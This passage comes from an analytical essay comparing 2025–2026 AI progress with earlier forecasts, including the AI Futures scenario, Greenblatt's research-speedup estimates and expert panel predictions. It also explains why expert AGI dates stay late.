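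The scenario most clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The record reached only 74.5%. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Whether time horizons grew more slowly than forecast depends on which graph counts as the forecast. They grew at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in the corrected version, which predicted slower growth.

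By August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. If progress was 65% of what the scenario expected by the end of 2025 and 75% by mid-August, it must have run at almost 90% of the scenario's pace in between. That looks like acceleration, especially since the scenario assumes that progress speeds up. But the second grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, so part of the improvement could come from the change in what was counted. AI Futures Project had also expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign of this.

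During 2025, the authors pushed their dates for major milestones later. In spring 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's revised time horizons and the result for Opus 4.6 among the reasons for the change. The new date is a response to evidence already discussed, so treating it as a separate sign of acceleration would count that evidence twice.

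In August the authors shifted most of the weight in their forecast from time horizons to how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programming twice as fast, that the speedup factor minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 then takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would give November 2027. The growth rate rests largely on surveys of Anthropic's staff, a kind of evidence that METR considers very weak.

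### Greenblatt's expected research speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI*, written in April, gave a similar overall estimate of 1.15 or 1.2, well below the 1.6 for engineering alone. One reason for the gap is that better algorithms account for only part of AI progress, 60% to 80% by Greenblatt's guess.

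If algorithms account for 70% of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.2 times means that algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI's contribution at Anthropic is a factor of about 1.7, which would require algorithms to improve about twice as fast.

Greenblatt's range therefore looks too low, at least for Anthropic. It isn't clearly wrong, because its top end of 1.3 is the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. The two estimates are also for different times, since Greenblatt wrote before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and METR's estimate is for October.

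Greenblatt had already revised a related forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Greenblatt had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, because companies had already made the easiest gains from reinforcement learning. After the results of early 2026, Greenblatt expected faster progress than in 2025 and raised the probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

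The largest error was on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected AI's 50% time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. An AI agent can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes. Greenblatt thought that models' judgement was improving much more slowly. A forecast can therefore be much too low for one kind of work and less wrong about others.

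Greenblatt was more sceptical of AI companies' own predictions. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance at about 6%. The date hasn't arrived yet, but Anthropic's staff told METR in autumn 2026 that AI was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

### Panels that expected too little

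In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

One surprise of this size proves little. The tournament had 172 questions, and if each had one possible outcome with a 2.3% chance, we would expect about four of those outcomes to occur. But a later panel was also too cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Assuming the same chance each year, that implies about 6% in the first year, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came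 within that year.

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at an hour and a half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Both imply a doubling about every seven months, the rate before the 2024 speed-up. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Naam later cited four hours for the same model, which is already above both medians.

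These panels were too cautious about mathematics in both 2025 and 2026, which is consistent with a lasting tendency to underestimate progress. Because the AI Digest's respondents were about right for 2025, a similar survey for 2026 would be a better test of whether progress has sped up since.

### Why experts still say 2050

The same panel also forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all work that isn't mainly physical. To qualify, an AI system on sale to the public had to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The superforecasters'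 median date was 2047.

These dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

Such dates are compatible with fast progress on benchmarks because the definition covers every occupation, so AI won't meet it until its slowest-improving skills are good enough. Suppose two kinds of work each require a time horizon 1,000 times as long as AI has now, which is about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it recently has for software tasks, AI would get there in a little over three years. If it doubles every 20 months, the pace METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving system, AI would take almost 17 years. Cotra's list shows a similar split, with AI proving new theorems but not yet organising a wedding.

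Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the main unresolved questions in this kind of forecasting. Running a shop gives an AI system much less feedback to learn from than programming does, and replacing people entirely takes much more than 50% reliability. But if AI takes over AI research, it could also speed up progress on the skills that are now improving slowly, and extrapolating from their present pace would then give dates that are far too late.

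The wording of the question could also explain some of the gap. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. The panel's answers suggest a similar problem. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours only by 2030, but even the old seven-month trend would reach it in September 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown soon after 2026, or they answered less carefully when asked for a date than for a number.
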